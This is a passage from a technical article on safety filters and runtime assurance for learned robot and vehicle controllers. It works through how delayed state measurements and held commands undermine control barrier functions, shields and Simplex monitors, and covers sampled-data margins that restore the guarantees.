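# Safety filters and runtime assurance for learned controllers that act on out-of-date state information

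## Safety filters, runtime assurance and the sources of delay

A safety filter is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it controls, which engineers call the plant. If a command from the controller is safe given the state of the plant, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter changes the command just enough to make it safe. Runtime assurance is the wider system around an unverified controller. It consists of a monitor, switching logic, and a simple, verified fallback controller that takes over when the monitor triggers a switch. Cars, aircraft, spacecraft and walking robots use some form of runtime assurance.

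Safety filters and runtime assurance systems check commands against a state that is always somewhat out of date, because sensors, networks, processors and motors take time. Most safety proofs assume that the current state is known, so they may not hold when the data is old.

### Why the check is separate

The controller behind the filter is often learned, typically a neural network that maps camera images or other readings to motor commands. It is called the nominal policy, and the filter's designer assumes nothing about its safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) explains the arrangement in terms of certification. Commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as about one in a billion flight hours, and the complexity of a neural network often rules out a rigorous guarantee. A small, separate filter is easier to verify because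 it has no performance goals, its proof does not get harder as the network grows, and nobody has to redo that proof after retraining. The tutorial warns that the filter should add to a designer's confidence in the controller and cannot replace that confidence.

In its running example, a human takes the place of the network. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft had therefore been losing at least 900 feet a second, so an altitude reading a tenth of a second old would have been about 90 feet too high.

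Researchers now use the same structure with neural networks. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the nominal policy controls a robot arm from camera images, and the filter's only input is the same images. One of the paper's filters kept a bag from spilling but also stopped the policy from lifting it. The definition includes "as little as possible" because a filter that intervenes too much keeps the system safe but prevents it from doing its task.

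### What the check promises

The useful safety guarantee is forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in a certain set of states never leaves it. The set must exclude every state from which a violation is already inevitable. Guaranteeing only that there is no collision at this instant is too weak, because a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

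A control barrier function turns this into something a computer can check at each step. It is a function $h$ of the state $x$, non-negative on the safe set and negative outside. Suppose the plant obeys $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state some admissible command satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x)),$$

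where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Far inside the safe set $h$ is large, so the condition lets $h$ fall quickly. Near the boundary it permits less and less, and at $h=0$ it permits no fall at all. If the slope of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the system in the set for as long as the motion continues. Should noise push the system outside, the condition forces $h$ upwards again.

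The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, at every step:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The safety filter picks the command $u$ nearest to the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$ among those that satisfy the barrier condition. The condition is linear in $u$, so a processor can solve this optimization problem quickly.

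A cart approaching a wall, an example that Hobbs and colleagues also use, shows how the filter works. The cart is $d$ metres away, moves at $v$ metres per second, and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². It needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop, so a suitable barrier function is $h = 2d - v^2$. Distance alone would not work, because its rate of change, $-v$, does not contain the command. With $\alpha(h)=h$ the condition becomes $2v(1+u) \le 2d - v^2$. Suppose the nominal policy commands full acceleration, $u=1$, when the cart is moving at 1 m/s. Two metres from the wall, the filter reduces the acceleration to 0.5 m/s². At one metre it brakes at 0.5 m/s², and at half a metre it brakes at the full 1 m/s². Full braking always satisfies the condition inside the safe set, so the program always has a solution there.

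For digital controllers, which work in steps, the condition is $h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma h(x_k)$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Applying the condition repeatedly gives $h(x_k) \ge \gamma^k h(x_0)$, so $h$ cannot become negative if it starts non-negative, as *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) shows.

Everything in these formulas depends on $x$, the state at the moment the command acts. If the program instead uses the cart's position from a moment earlier, when the cart was farther from the wall, its answer is right for that position but may not be right for the position where the command acts.

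### Shields and the Simplex pattern

A shield is a safety filter for a discrete model, in which the plant has finitely many states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before the learner runs, by solving a game between the system and its environment. In each round the environment chooses an input and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The solution gives the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. For a car heading towards a cliff, the winning region ends well before the edge, so the car has to slow down early. The shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces an action only if that action is unsafe. The model used in the game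 can be coarse, provided it allows for everything the real environment can do.

The Simplex pattern switches controllers, whereas a barrier filter adjusts the command. It has an unverified controller, a monitor, a fallback controller and a switch. In the version Hobbs and colleagues describe, the monitor computes the state the proposed command would lead to and tests whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there. States that pass the test form the recoverable set. The designer can compute this set in advance, or the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre at each step. If the test fails, the switch hands control to the fallback, which in the ground-collision system was a roll and pull-up. An abrupt switch is rougher on passengers and motors than a gradual correction, but simple switching logic is easier to verify.

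Shields and Simplex monitors both begin from the current state, just as the barrier condition does.

### Where the delay comes from

Delay accumulates at each step between a robot's camera and its motion. An image shows the world at the moment of exposure, and exposure and readout both take time. The image then travels to a computer. If a shared server runs the policy, the request may also wait in a queue, which *PhyAI* (2026) counts separately from transfer and inference. Next, an estimator turns images and joint readings into positions and speeds. It often smooths over several readings to suppress noise, which makes the estimate lag further. The nominal policy then computes a command and the filter checks it, which also takes time. The filters in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) evaluate $h$ and its gradient several hundred times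 a second, which leaves a few milliseconds at most for each evaluation. The command then goes to the motors, and the arm's motion changes slightly later.

A further delay arises because each command stays in force until the next one replaces it, one sampling period later. This delay is easy to forget because no component is slow.

Two groups measured most of these stages on real robot arms. *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) times a small network that corrects the output of a slower planner, and *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) times a single policy network. Both robots run at 10 commands per second.

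| Stage | *Catch Me If You Can* | *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 62 ms | about 30 ms, with transfer |
| Transfer between programs | 4 ms | included above |
| Preprocessing | 0.06 ms | about 5 ms |
| Network inference | 1.95 ms | about 5 ms |
| Communication with robot, actuation | 3 ms | not listed |
| Total before the hold | 71 ms | about 40 ms |
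| Hold | 100 ms | 100 ms |

In both cases the network accounts for little of the total delay, and the hold is longer than everything before it. A faster network would barely help either robot, but a slower one can hurt. When the second group raised inference time to 60 ms, they saw jitter and a substantial loss of performance. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), which concerns large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, identifies two further delays in the robot's hardware that faster inference does not remove: joint sensors report motion late, and motion follows a command late.

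Measurement delay is the time between a state occurring and the filter receiving it. Input delay is the time between a command being issued and taking effect. The filter's computation falls between these two delays. The filter does not have to use the same measurement as the policy, and if it can read the joint sensors again after the policy's inference, its data are more recent than the policy's.

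Data age, also called staleness or age of information, is the time since the measurement now in use was taken. A measurement with time stamp $t_m$ has age $t - t_m$ at time $t$. Age grows steadily while a command holds and drops when a command based on newer data replaces it. In the first robot of the table, a command takes effect 71 ms after the image it is based on and stays in force for another 100 ms, so the data age reaches about 171 ms just before each replacement, assuming constant delays. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, use the term observation age for the time since an action's source observation, and point out that measuring it requires aligned clocks. Data from each sensor has its own age, so a joint reading may be a few milliseconds old when the camera image used with it is ten times older.

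Much of this delay goes unnoticed during development. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that many simulators advance the physics only after the policy returns an action, so inference appears to take no time. In *Homeward* (2026), learned robot policies lost between 15 and 48 points when given observations that were 0.25 seconds old.

### When the two delays are the same problem

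For the system's own state, measurement delay and input delay are interchangeable under fairly mild conditions. Let time run in steps and let the delay be $k$ steps. With a measurement delay, the filter chooses the command $u_t$ at time $t$, and its newest state is $x_{t-k}$. With an input delay, it must choose $u_t$ already at time $t-k$, and its newest state is again $x_{t-k}$. Either way it has a record of the commands issued for the steps between. The command that acts at time $t$ therefore rests on the same information:

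$$\big(x_{t-k},\ u_{t-k},\ \dots,\ u_{t-1}\big).$$

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, call this the augmented state. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves for input delay that adding the pending commands to the state gives an equivalent problem without delay. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sintes, Bušić and Zhu, 2026) proves that the two kinds of delay allow the same policies and produce trajectories with the same probabilities. The proof assumes that commands take effect in the order they were issued and that the first $k$ commands are based on the same starting information. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the delays also add up, so a measurement delay of three steps and an input delay of two amount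 to a delay of five.

If the filter has a model of the plant, $x_{i+1} = F(x_i,u_i)$, it can predict the state in which the new command will take effect by applying $F$ to the old state $k$ times with the recorded commands. This requires the correct $k$ and $F$, and a record of the commands the filter sent, which may differ from those the nominal policy proposed. Even then, an unexpected disturbance, such as a gust, at time $t$ cannot influence any command that acts before $t+k$, regardless of the source of the delay.

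The scheme doesn't work for another car, because its next position depends on its driver's commands, which the filter has no record of. Rolling the old state forward then gives a set of possible positions, one for every way the driver could have braked, steered or accelerated since the measurement. Sintes and colleagues found a related failure in experiments where the agents' actions affected one another and each agent kept only its own last observation and its own commands. Under these conditions, the two kinds of delay led to different best policies. The delays are still equivalent if agents use their complete histories, but a history of old observations doesn't include what the other driver did afterwards. The agents were also cooperating towards a shared reward, so the result applies only indirectly to strangers in traffic, who are unlikely to be easier to predict.

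### Five answers

The simplest way to handle delay is to tighten the safety condition by enough to cover whatever could have changed since the measurement. Where a good model exists, a predictor can use the commands already issued to project the old state forward, and the filter checks the new command against the projected state. A third approach builds the delay into the filter's computation, so that the filter permits only commands that are safe in the worst case, given everything that may have happened since the measurement. Runtime assurance can also monitor the age of the data and hand control to the fallback once that age passes a limit. Finally, the designer can train the nominal policy to handle delay, though such training gives no safety guarantee by itself. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (Zhan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this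 with a network that infers the present state from delayed observations.

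## How out-of-date data defeats a safety filter

A safety filter that works from old data can apply its rule correctly and still let a machine crash. The error from old data depends on which way the machine is moving, whereas sensor noise can make a reading too high or too low at any time. A machine heading for the boundary of the safe set had a larger $h$ a moment ago than it has now, so old data make it appear safer than it is. When the machine moves away from the boundary, the error reverses and the filter intervenes needlessly.

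### Braking a fifth of a second late

A vehicle driving towards a wall can brake at up to 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so the barrier function $h = d - v^2/10$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, is the distance that would be left if it braked fully now. Suppose the filter passes every command while $h$ is positive and brakes fully once $h$ reaches zero. This works with current data, because under full braking the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the wall. $h$ therefore stays at zero, and the vehicle stops just as it reaches the wall.

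Now let the data be 0.2 seconds old. The filter reads a distance of 10 m and a speed of 10 m/s, computes $h = 0$ and brakes fully. But the policy was accelerating at 3 m/s² for the whole 0.2 seconds since the measurement, because every earlier reading had given a positive $h$. The true values are therefore

$$v = 10 + 3(0.2) = 10.6 \text{ m/s}, \qquad d = 10 - 10(0.2) - \tfrac{1}{2}(3)(0.2)^2 = 7.94 \text{ m}.$$

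The vehicle needs 11.24 m to stop from 10.6 m/s, which is 3.30 m more than the remaining distance to the wall. It hits the wall at $\sqrt{10.6^2 - 2(5)(7.94)} \approx 5.7$ m/s, or about 21 km/h.

Nothing in the vehicle malfunctioned. The readings were accurate when the sensors took them, and full braking was the right command for the state the filter read. Newer readings cannot help because the vehicle is already braking as hard as it can. The vehicle's movement during the delay accounts for 2.06 m of the missing 3.30 m, and its gain in speed accounts for the other 1.24 m, so correcting the distance alone would still leave it short.

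Fresher data reduce the impact speed, but less than proportionally. If the policy accelerates throughout, data that are $\tau$ seconds old lead to an impact at $\sqrt{160\tau + 24\tau^2}$ m/s, which for short delays grows with the square root of $\tau$. Cutting the delay to a tenth, 20 ms, still leaves an impact at 1.8 m/s. Adding a margin to $h$ prevents the impact in this example, as the section on safety margins shows.

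### How much delay a barrier filter tolerates

Delay can also defeat a barrier filter, even though the filter begins to slow the vehicle before $h$ reaches zero. An example with a very simple plant shows how much delay causes this failure.

Take a cart at distance $x$ from a wall, and let the controller set the cart's speed directly. With $h = x$ and $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the barrier condition is $\dot{x} \ge -\gamma x$. The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast the cart may approach. At $\gamma = 5$ per second, it may move at 5 m/s when it is one metre away and at 0.5 m/s when it is ten centimetres away. If the nominal policy always asks for more speed than this, the filter keeps the cart exactly at the limit, so $\dot{x} = -\gamma x$. The distance then shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero. With data of age $\tau$, the filter calculates the limit from the old distance instead:

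$$\dot{x}(t) = -\gamma\, x(t-\tau).$$

*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) describes how this equation behaves for $\gamma = 1$, and rescaling time gives the result for any other value. Suppose $x$ was constant and positive before the motion began. If $\gamma\tau \le 1/e \approx 0.37$, the distance falls steadily towards zero and stays positive. If $\gamma\tau$ is between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$, the distance swings back and forth through zero, but the swings die out. Above $\pi/2$, the swings grow without limit. For $\gamma = 5$ per second, the thresholds are delays of 74 ms and 314 ms.

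The number $1/e$ comes from looking for a solution that decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$ without changing sign. Substituting this into the equation gives $\gamma = \lambda e^{-\lambda\tau}$. The right-hand side is largest at $\lambda = 1/\tau$, where it equals $1/(e\tau)$. If $\gamma$ is larger than that, no real $\lambda$ satisfies the equation and every nonzero solution oscillates.

Between the two thresholds, the filter is unsafe but the system is stable. Starting one metre from the wall with a delay of 100 ms, the cart would go about 4 cm past the wall's position before turning back. With a delay of 250 ms, it would go 75 cm past. In both cases the distance eventually settles at zero, so an engineer who tested only for stability would approve both designs. *Control Theory Tutorial* (Frank, 2018) plots the same equation with a gain of 5, and the oscillations die out with a lag of 0.25 seconds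 but grow with a lag of 0.33 seconds. A temporary overshoot may be acceptable in the textbook, where the target is a set point, but here it means the cart hits the wall.

Because only the product $\gamma\tau$ matters, a filter with a larger $\gamma$ tolerates less delay. The limit is 368 ms at $\gamma = 1$ per second and 37 ms at $\gamma = 10$ per second. A filter with a large $\gamma$ lets the cart keep its speed until it is close to the wall and then relies on slowing it quickly. At speed $\gamma x$, the cart covers a fraction $\gamma\tau$ of the distance $x$ during one delay. The condition $\gamma\tau \le 1/e$ limits this fraction to about 37% of the measured distance before the filter can respond. Frank finds the same pattern for stability, with a smaller lag destabilising the system when the gain is greater. Lowering $\gamma$ allows more delay, but the cart then has to approach every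 obstacle more slowly.

The first robot arm in the table above took 71 ms from image to motion, which is just within the limit for $\gamma = 5$. But the arm also held each command for 100 ms, and the cart would pass through the wall if it held its commands that long.

Smoothing can be worse than a plain delay of the same average length. Haskovec gives a stricter limit for an estimator that averages past readings with weights that decay exponentially with age. For this estimator, $\gamma$ times the average age must not exceed 1/4, which means at most 50 ms at $\gamma = 5$, compared with 74 ms for a plain delay. The cart always settles at the wall eventually, however heavy the smoothing, so a stability test would never detect the problem.

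*Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (Molnar, Kiss and colleagues, 2021) simulates this kind of failure for adaptive cruise control, in which an automated car follows a car with a human driver. The barrier function, $h = 2d - v$, limits the automated car's speed in metres per second to twice the gap in metres, and the filter uses $\gamma = 3$ per second. The delay between command and acceleration is one second, the upper end of the range the paper gives for passenger cars. A filter designed without delay let the car exceed this limit even when the car in front drove at constant speed. The simple cart's safety threshold of $1/e$ does not carry over exactly, because this barrier function depends on speed as well as distance, but $\gamma\tau$ is 3 here, about eight times that threshold.

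Whether a delay is long depends on how quickly the situation changes. Molnar and colleagues give typical delays of milliseconds for robots, a few tenths of a second for automated vehicles and days for epidemic models, where the delay comes from incubation and testing. They include epidemics because barrier functions can also limit the number of infections, as they describe in *Synthesizing Safety-Critical Controllers for Systems with Input Delay*.

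### Constraint estimators with old inputs

The cart and the vehicle have known equations of motion. When nobody can write such equations down, a designer may train a constraint estimator, a model that predicts how close a command will bring the system to violating a constraint. One simple design, a safety layer, uses a learned linear model. Let $c_t$ be a quantity that must not exceed a limit $C$, such as the force in a gripper. A network learns from recorded data how strongly each part of the command $a_t$ affects the next value:

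$$c_{t+1} \approx c_t + g(s_t)\cdot a_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the state and $g$ is the learned gradient. The layer then looks for the command closest to the nominal one for which the predicted value stays within the limit. With a single constraint, the answer is a formula:

$$a^{*} = a_{\text{nom}} - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c_t + g\cdot a_{\text{nom}} - C}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right).$$

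The model assumes that the state and the command together determine what happens next. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) explains that this stops being true when the observation is old, because the outcome then also depends on earlier states and commands. The error enters the safety layer in two places.

If the constraint value $c$ has risen by $\Delta$ since it was measured, the layer corrects the command too little and lets it raise $c$ by $\Delta$ more than the limit $C$ allows. When the correction is active and the model is otherwise exact, the next value is $C + \Delta$. Suppose a gripper must not exceed 10 newtons, the present force is 9 newtons and one unit of command adds 2 newtons. If the policy outputs one unit, a layer with current data predicts 11 newtons and halves the command. A layer using an earlier reading of 8 newtons predicts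 10 and passes the command unchanged, so the force rises to 11.

An old gradient $\hat{g}$ causes an error even if the constraint value is current. When the correction is active, the next value exceeds the limit by $(g - \hat{g})\cdot a^{*}$, so larger commands produce larger errors. In the gripper example, the object may have been soft when it was measured, adding only 1 newton per unit, and then stiffened as the gripper compressed it. The layer predicts $9 + 1 = 10$ newtons and again passes a command that produces 11. If the value and the gradient are both old, the errors combine. The layer would predict 10 newtons for a command of two units and pass it, but the true force would reach 13.

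The gradient also determines the direction of the correction. If the gradient has turned by an angle $\theta$ since the measurement, without changing length, the correction lowers the constraint value by only $\cos\theta$ times the expected amount. At 60 degrees the correction has half its expected effect, and beyond 90 degrees it makes the violation worse. This could happen to a robot driving between two posts if the nearer post was on its left at the measurement but is on its right when the command acts. The layer then steers the robot away from the left post and towards the right one.

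Training the estimator on delayed data only partly solves the problem. The network can learn the average change in the constraint value during the delay, but this average depends on the policy that collected the data. The average is wrong for a new policy that accelerates more often, and even a correct average underestimates the change in many individual cases.

Some reinforcement learning methods limit cost over time instead of checking individual commands. They require the expected total $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t c_t\big]$, where $c_t$ is now the cost of a violation at step $t$, to stay within a budget. If each collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, a robot that collides once in every hundred trips meets the requirement. Such a limit can make a policy safer on average, but it doesn't require the filter to change a command that an old reading has made dangerous. And if the policy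 was trained in a simulator without delay, the expected total applies to the simulated system, not to the real robot, which acts on delayed readings.

### What the filter does not know about the policy

In the braking example, the policy had accelerated since the measurement. The same reading of 10 m and 10 m/s can correspond to very different present states, depending on what the policy did during the 0.2 seconds. In each row of the table below, the vehicle brakes fully from now on.

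| Policy since the measurement | Speed now | Distance now | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braked at 5 m/s² | 9.0 m/s | 8.10 m | 8.10 m | Stops at the wall |
| Kept its speed | 10.0 m/s | 8.00 m | 10.00 m | Impact at 4.5 m/s |
| Accelerated at 3 m/s² | 10.6 m/s | 7.94 m | 11.24 m | Impact at 5.7 m/s |

With a hand-written controller, a designer can sometimes rule out the case in the last row. If the code always brakes within 15 m of an obstacle, the vehicle cannot have accelerated when it was 10 m away. A neural network gives no such guarantee, since a small change in the image may change its command completely. Unless the filter uses a record of the commands that reached the motors, it has to allow for everything the motors and brakes can do.

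### A filter four times too slow

A learned filter can itself add much of the delay. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) presents a filter for a simulated robot arm, with the safety rule given as a sentence such as "avoid the wine bottle". A large vision-language network turns the camera images, the sentence and the arm's position into a list of numbers, which a critic (a learned constraint estimator) uses to score the nominal command. If the score is too low, the filter generates and scores 100 random variations of the nominal command and 100 commands from a second policy trained only for safety. It then sends the arm the acceptable command closest to the nominal one.

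The arm runs at 20 commands per second, which leaves 50 ms for each. The researchers timed the filter on a data-centre graphics processor, averaging over 100 steps:

| Part of the filter | Time |
|---|---|
| Encoding the images, sentence and arm position | about 42 ms |
| Scoring one command | about 0.4 ms |
| Producing one command from the safety policy | about 0.4 ms |
| Total if the safety policy simply takes over | about 43 ms |
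| Total with the search for the closest safe command | about 220 ms |

The full filter therefore took more than four times as long as the arm's schedule allows. The search took about four-fifths of that time because a neural network's score, unlike the barrier condition, is not linear in the command, so the filter has to try many candidates. The data are old here mainly because the filter searches for a command close to the nominal one.

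This delay did not affect the test results, because the simulator waited for the filter to finish. In the block-grabbing task, the camera-based filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 76% to 46%, while task success fell from 100% to 40%. The tests left out the filter's computing time, so we can't tell from them how many collisions it would prevent on a real arm.

A real arm needs some command during the 220 ms the filter takes to calculate. It could continue with the previous command, stop, or carry out the nominal command unchecked, and the test covers none of these. If it continued and the filter began each calculation only after the last one had ended, the data used to calculate a command would be 220 ms old when the command took effect and 440 ms old when the next one replaced it, not counting delays from the camera and motors. In the grabbing task, the arm's controller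 permits up to 5 cm of movement along each axis in a 50 ms step, and the safety margin around an obstacle is 2 cm. At full speed, the arm could travel several times the width of the margin before a new command arrived.

Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware would need a faster search or the simpler mode in which the safety policy takes over. In the camera-based tests, the simpler mode had similar collision rates: 44% versus 46% for grabbing a block and 66% versus 72% for wiping a table. But it completed only 33% of three-block stacks, compared with 52%. The simulator waited in these tests too, so the results don't reflect the remaining 43 ms. The nominal controller was also a short hand-written program that needed less than half a millisecond. A large learned policy would have to run within the 7 ms left over, or it would make the data even older.

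The obstacles (a milk box, a wine bottle and a book) did not move by themselves, so on a real table only the arm's motion would have made the data wrong. A person reaching for the bottle would add a second source of error. A simulator that pauses while the filter calculates would hide this error too, because the person's hand would also stop.

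## Barrier conditions that hold between samples

Even a filter with fresh data can let the braking vehicle of the previous section hit the wall, because the vehicle holds each command until the next one arrives. Suppose the filter reads the exact distance and speed every 0.1 seconds. At one reading, the speed is 10 m/s and $h$ is just above zero, so the filter passes the policy's command to accelerate at 3 m/s². Before the next reading, the vehicle travels 1.015 m and speeds up to 10.3 m/s, which adds 0.609 m to its stopping distance. Together these reduce $h$ by 1.62 m, and although the filter now brakes fully, the vehicle hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

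The filter can safely pass that command only if $h$ is at least 1.62 m beforehand. Sampled-data barrier conditions give this kind of reserve for other machines and commands. They assume that each measurement is exact and new at the sampling instant. The next section covers measurements that are already old when they arrive.

### What happens between two checks

The barrier condition $\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$ guarantees safety if it holds at every moment. A digital filter enforces it only at the sampling instants $t_k = kT$, and the machine then holds the command $u_k$ for the sampling period $T$. The state changes during that period, so $u_k$ may stop satisfying the condition before the next sample.

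The cart whose speed the controller sets directly is a mild case of the barrier condition failing between samples. At each sample the filter limits the approach speed to $\gamma x_k$, where $x_k$ is the distance to the wall, and the cart keeps that speed until the next sample. After a time $\tau$ its distance is $(1-\gamma\tau)x_k$. The ordinary condition fails immediately because it requires the cart to slow down as it approaches, but the cart does not pass through the wall as long as $\gamma T \le 1$. At $\gamma = 5$ per second this allows a hold of 200 ms, whereas the limit for a constant delay was 74 ms. The robot arm's 100 ms hold would therefore be safe for the cart with fresh data. The cart passes through the wall only when that hold is combined with the arm's 71 ms of earlier delay.

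In the cart's case, $h$ falls at a constant rate during the hold. If it falls at an increasing rate, $\gamma T \le 1$ is not enough. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2025) simulates a wheeled robot that has to drive around a circular obstacle to a target within five seconds, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. With the ordinary condition, the robot crossed the edge of the obstacle when it started out facing the obstacle directly or 15 degrees to one side, although $\gamma T$ was only 0.2.

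### A margin from the rate of change

The simplest remedy is to make the condition stricter at the sampling instant by as much as it could deteriorate before the next one. Call the slack in the condition

$$\varphi(x,u) = \dot h(x,u) + \alpha(h(x)).$$

The held command is safe if $\varphi(x(t),u_k) \ge 0$ throughout the period. Suppose that $\varphi$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit by which the state changes (a Lipschitz constant), and that the state moves at a speed of at most $V$. In a time $T$ the state moves by at most $VT$, so the slack shrinks by at most $LVT$. The filter therefore requires

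$$\varphi(x_k,u_k) \ \ge\ LVT.$$

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove that this condition keeps the safe set forward invariant. The condition is still linear in the command, so the filter can use the same quadratic program as before. $L$ and $V$ cover every command the motors can carry out, so the proof does not depend on the policy. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) uses the same kind of worst-case bound for groups of robots and matrix-valued barrier functions.

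Breeden and colleagues measure how conservative such a condition is in two ways. The controller margin is the amount by which the filter tightens the condition, here $LVT$. A larger controller margin makes the filter correct commands more strongly. The physical margin is the largest value of $h$ at which the tightened condition prevents $h$ from decreasing. It describes a strip along the inside edge of the safe set that the machine may be unable to use. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$ and constant bounds, the physical margin is $LVT/\gamma$.

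The strip is wide for the braking vehicle. At 10 m/s, with $\gamma = 1$ per second and all quantities in metres and seconds, $L$ is about 4.3 and $V$ about 11.4, so the controller margin is 4.9 m/s and the physical margin is 4.9 m. Raising $\gamma$ cannot narrow the strip below about 2.6 m, because $L$ grows with $\gamma$. The worst command the policy can give, however, uses up only 1.62 m.

These figures use bounds that only have to hold for speeds the vehicle can reach from 10 m/s within 0.1 seconds. If the designer computes one pair of bounds for all speeds up to 30 m/s, the margin at $\gamma = 1$ rises to about 25 m, and the filter applies it even when the vehicle is moving slowly. The main objection to sampled-data margins is that, with a global bound, the worst state in the safe set determines the margin for every state. One remedy is to compute local bounds at each step, over the states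 that the machine can reach before the next sample, and another is to bound a quantity that changes less.

### Bounding the curvature of $h$

The margin above keeps the ordinary barrier condition true for the whole period, which is more than safety requires. It is enough that $h$ stays non-negative. Let $\eta$ be a bound on how fast $\dot h$ can decrease during the hold, so that $\ddot h \ge -\eta$. The filter then requires

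$$\dot h(x_k,u_k) \ \ge\ -\gamma h(x_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}T\eta, \qquad \gamma T \le 1.$$

Integrating $\ddot h \ge -\eta$ twice shows that at any time $\tau$ into the period

$$h(t_k+\tau) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma\tau)\,h(x_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,\tau\,(T-\tau).$$

Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so $h$ is too. For the cart, $\eta$ is zero, so the only condition needed was $\gamma T \le 1$.

Breeden and colleagues prove that this controller margin is at most half the one built from $L$ and $V$. The physical margin also shrinks faster as the period gets shorter. With $\gamma = 1/T$ it is $\eta T^2/2$, so sampling ten times as often makes the strip a hundred times narrower, whereas the earlier margin shrinks only tenfold.

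In the braking example, $\dot h$ decreases fastest under full acceleration, by 4.8 m/s each second at any speed. The controller margin is therefore 0.24 m/s, and using global bounds adds no conservatism. With $\gamma = 1/T$ and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter allows the full 3 m/s² of acceleration once $h$ is at least 1.62 m, which equals the reserve calculated at the start. It requires braking of 0.12 m/s² at $h = 1$ m and 2.6 m/s² at $h = 0.5$ m. The unusable strip is 2.4 cm wide.

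Breeden and colleagues compare four conditions on two simulated machines with $T = 0.1$ seconds. A wheeled robot must get around an obstacle of radius 10, and a spacecraft must turn an instrument to a new direction while keeping it at least 36 degrees from a fixed object such as the sun. The oldest condition, which they adapt from work on robotic grasping, lets the error grow exponentially during the period. Another uses the largest change the ordinary condition can undergo in one period, without multiplying separate bounds. The table gives the margins calculated with global bounds. The physical margins are the lowest each method can approach by choosing $\alpha$.

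| Condition | Robot, controller margin | Robot, physical margin | Spacecraft, controller margin | Spacecraft, physical margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential error | 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 14.2 | 9.8 |
| $LVT$ | 570 | 0.54 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Largest actual change | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Curvature | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 0.013 |

The extreme numbers in the first row come from a Lipschitz constant of more than 1,000 in an exponent. They are valid bounds but useless for controlling a robot. In the simulations, the robot turned away from its target under the exponential and $LVT$ conditions, even with local bounds. The spacecraft eventually drifted away from its target under the global versions of the first three conditions, but not under their local versions, where those were tested. Breeden and colleagues then had the robot try to pass through a corridor 0.3 units wide. It got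 through under the curvature condition, with either local or global bounds, and stopped under the others.

Local bounds take computing time because the filter has to search the reachable states at every step. For the spacecraft, Breeden and colleagues could not easily compute those states online, so they used a larger ball around the current state, which makes the margin somewhat bigger than necessary. In *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting*, Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2026) build the local form of the curvature margin into safety filters for a turning vehicle and a multirotor.

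### Checking the state one period ahead

A filter with a good model can avoid derivatives altogether by simulating the hold. It predicts the state $x_{k+1}$ that a command would lead to at the next sample and evaluates $h$ there. Tan, Daş and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems*, require

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ \ge\ (1-c)\,h(x_k) + \delta, \qquad 0 < c \le 1,$$

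in the simplest version, where $h$ depends only on the state. Without $\delta$ this is the discrete-time barrier condition from the first section, which says nothing about the time between samples. The extra term closes that gap if

$$\delta \ \ge\ G\,V\,T,$$

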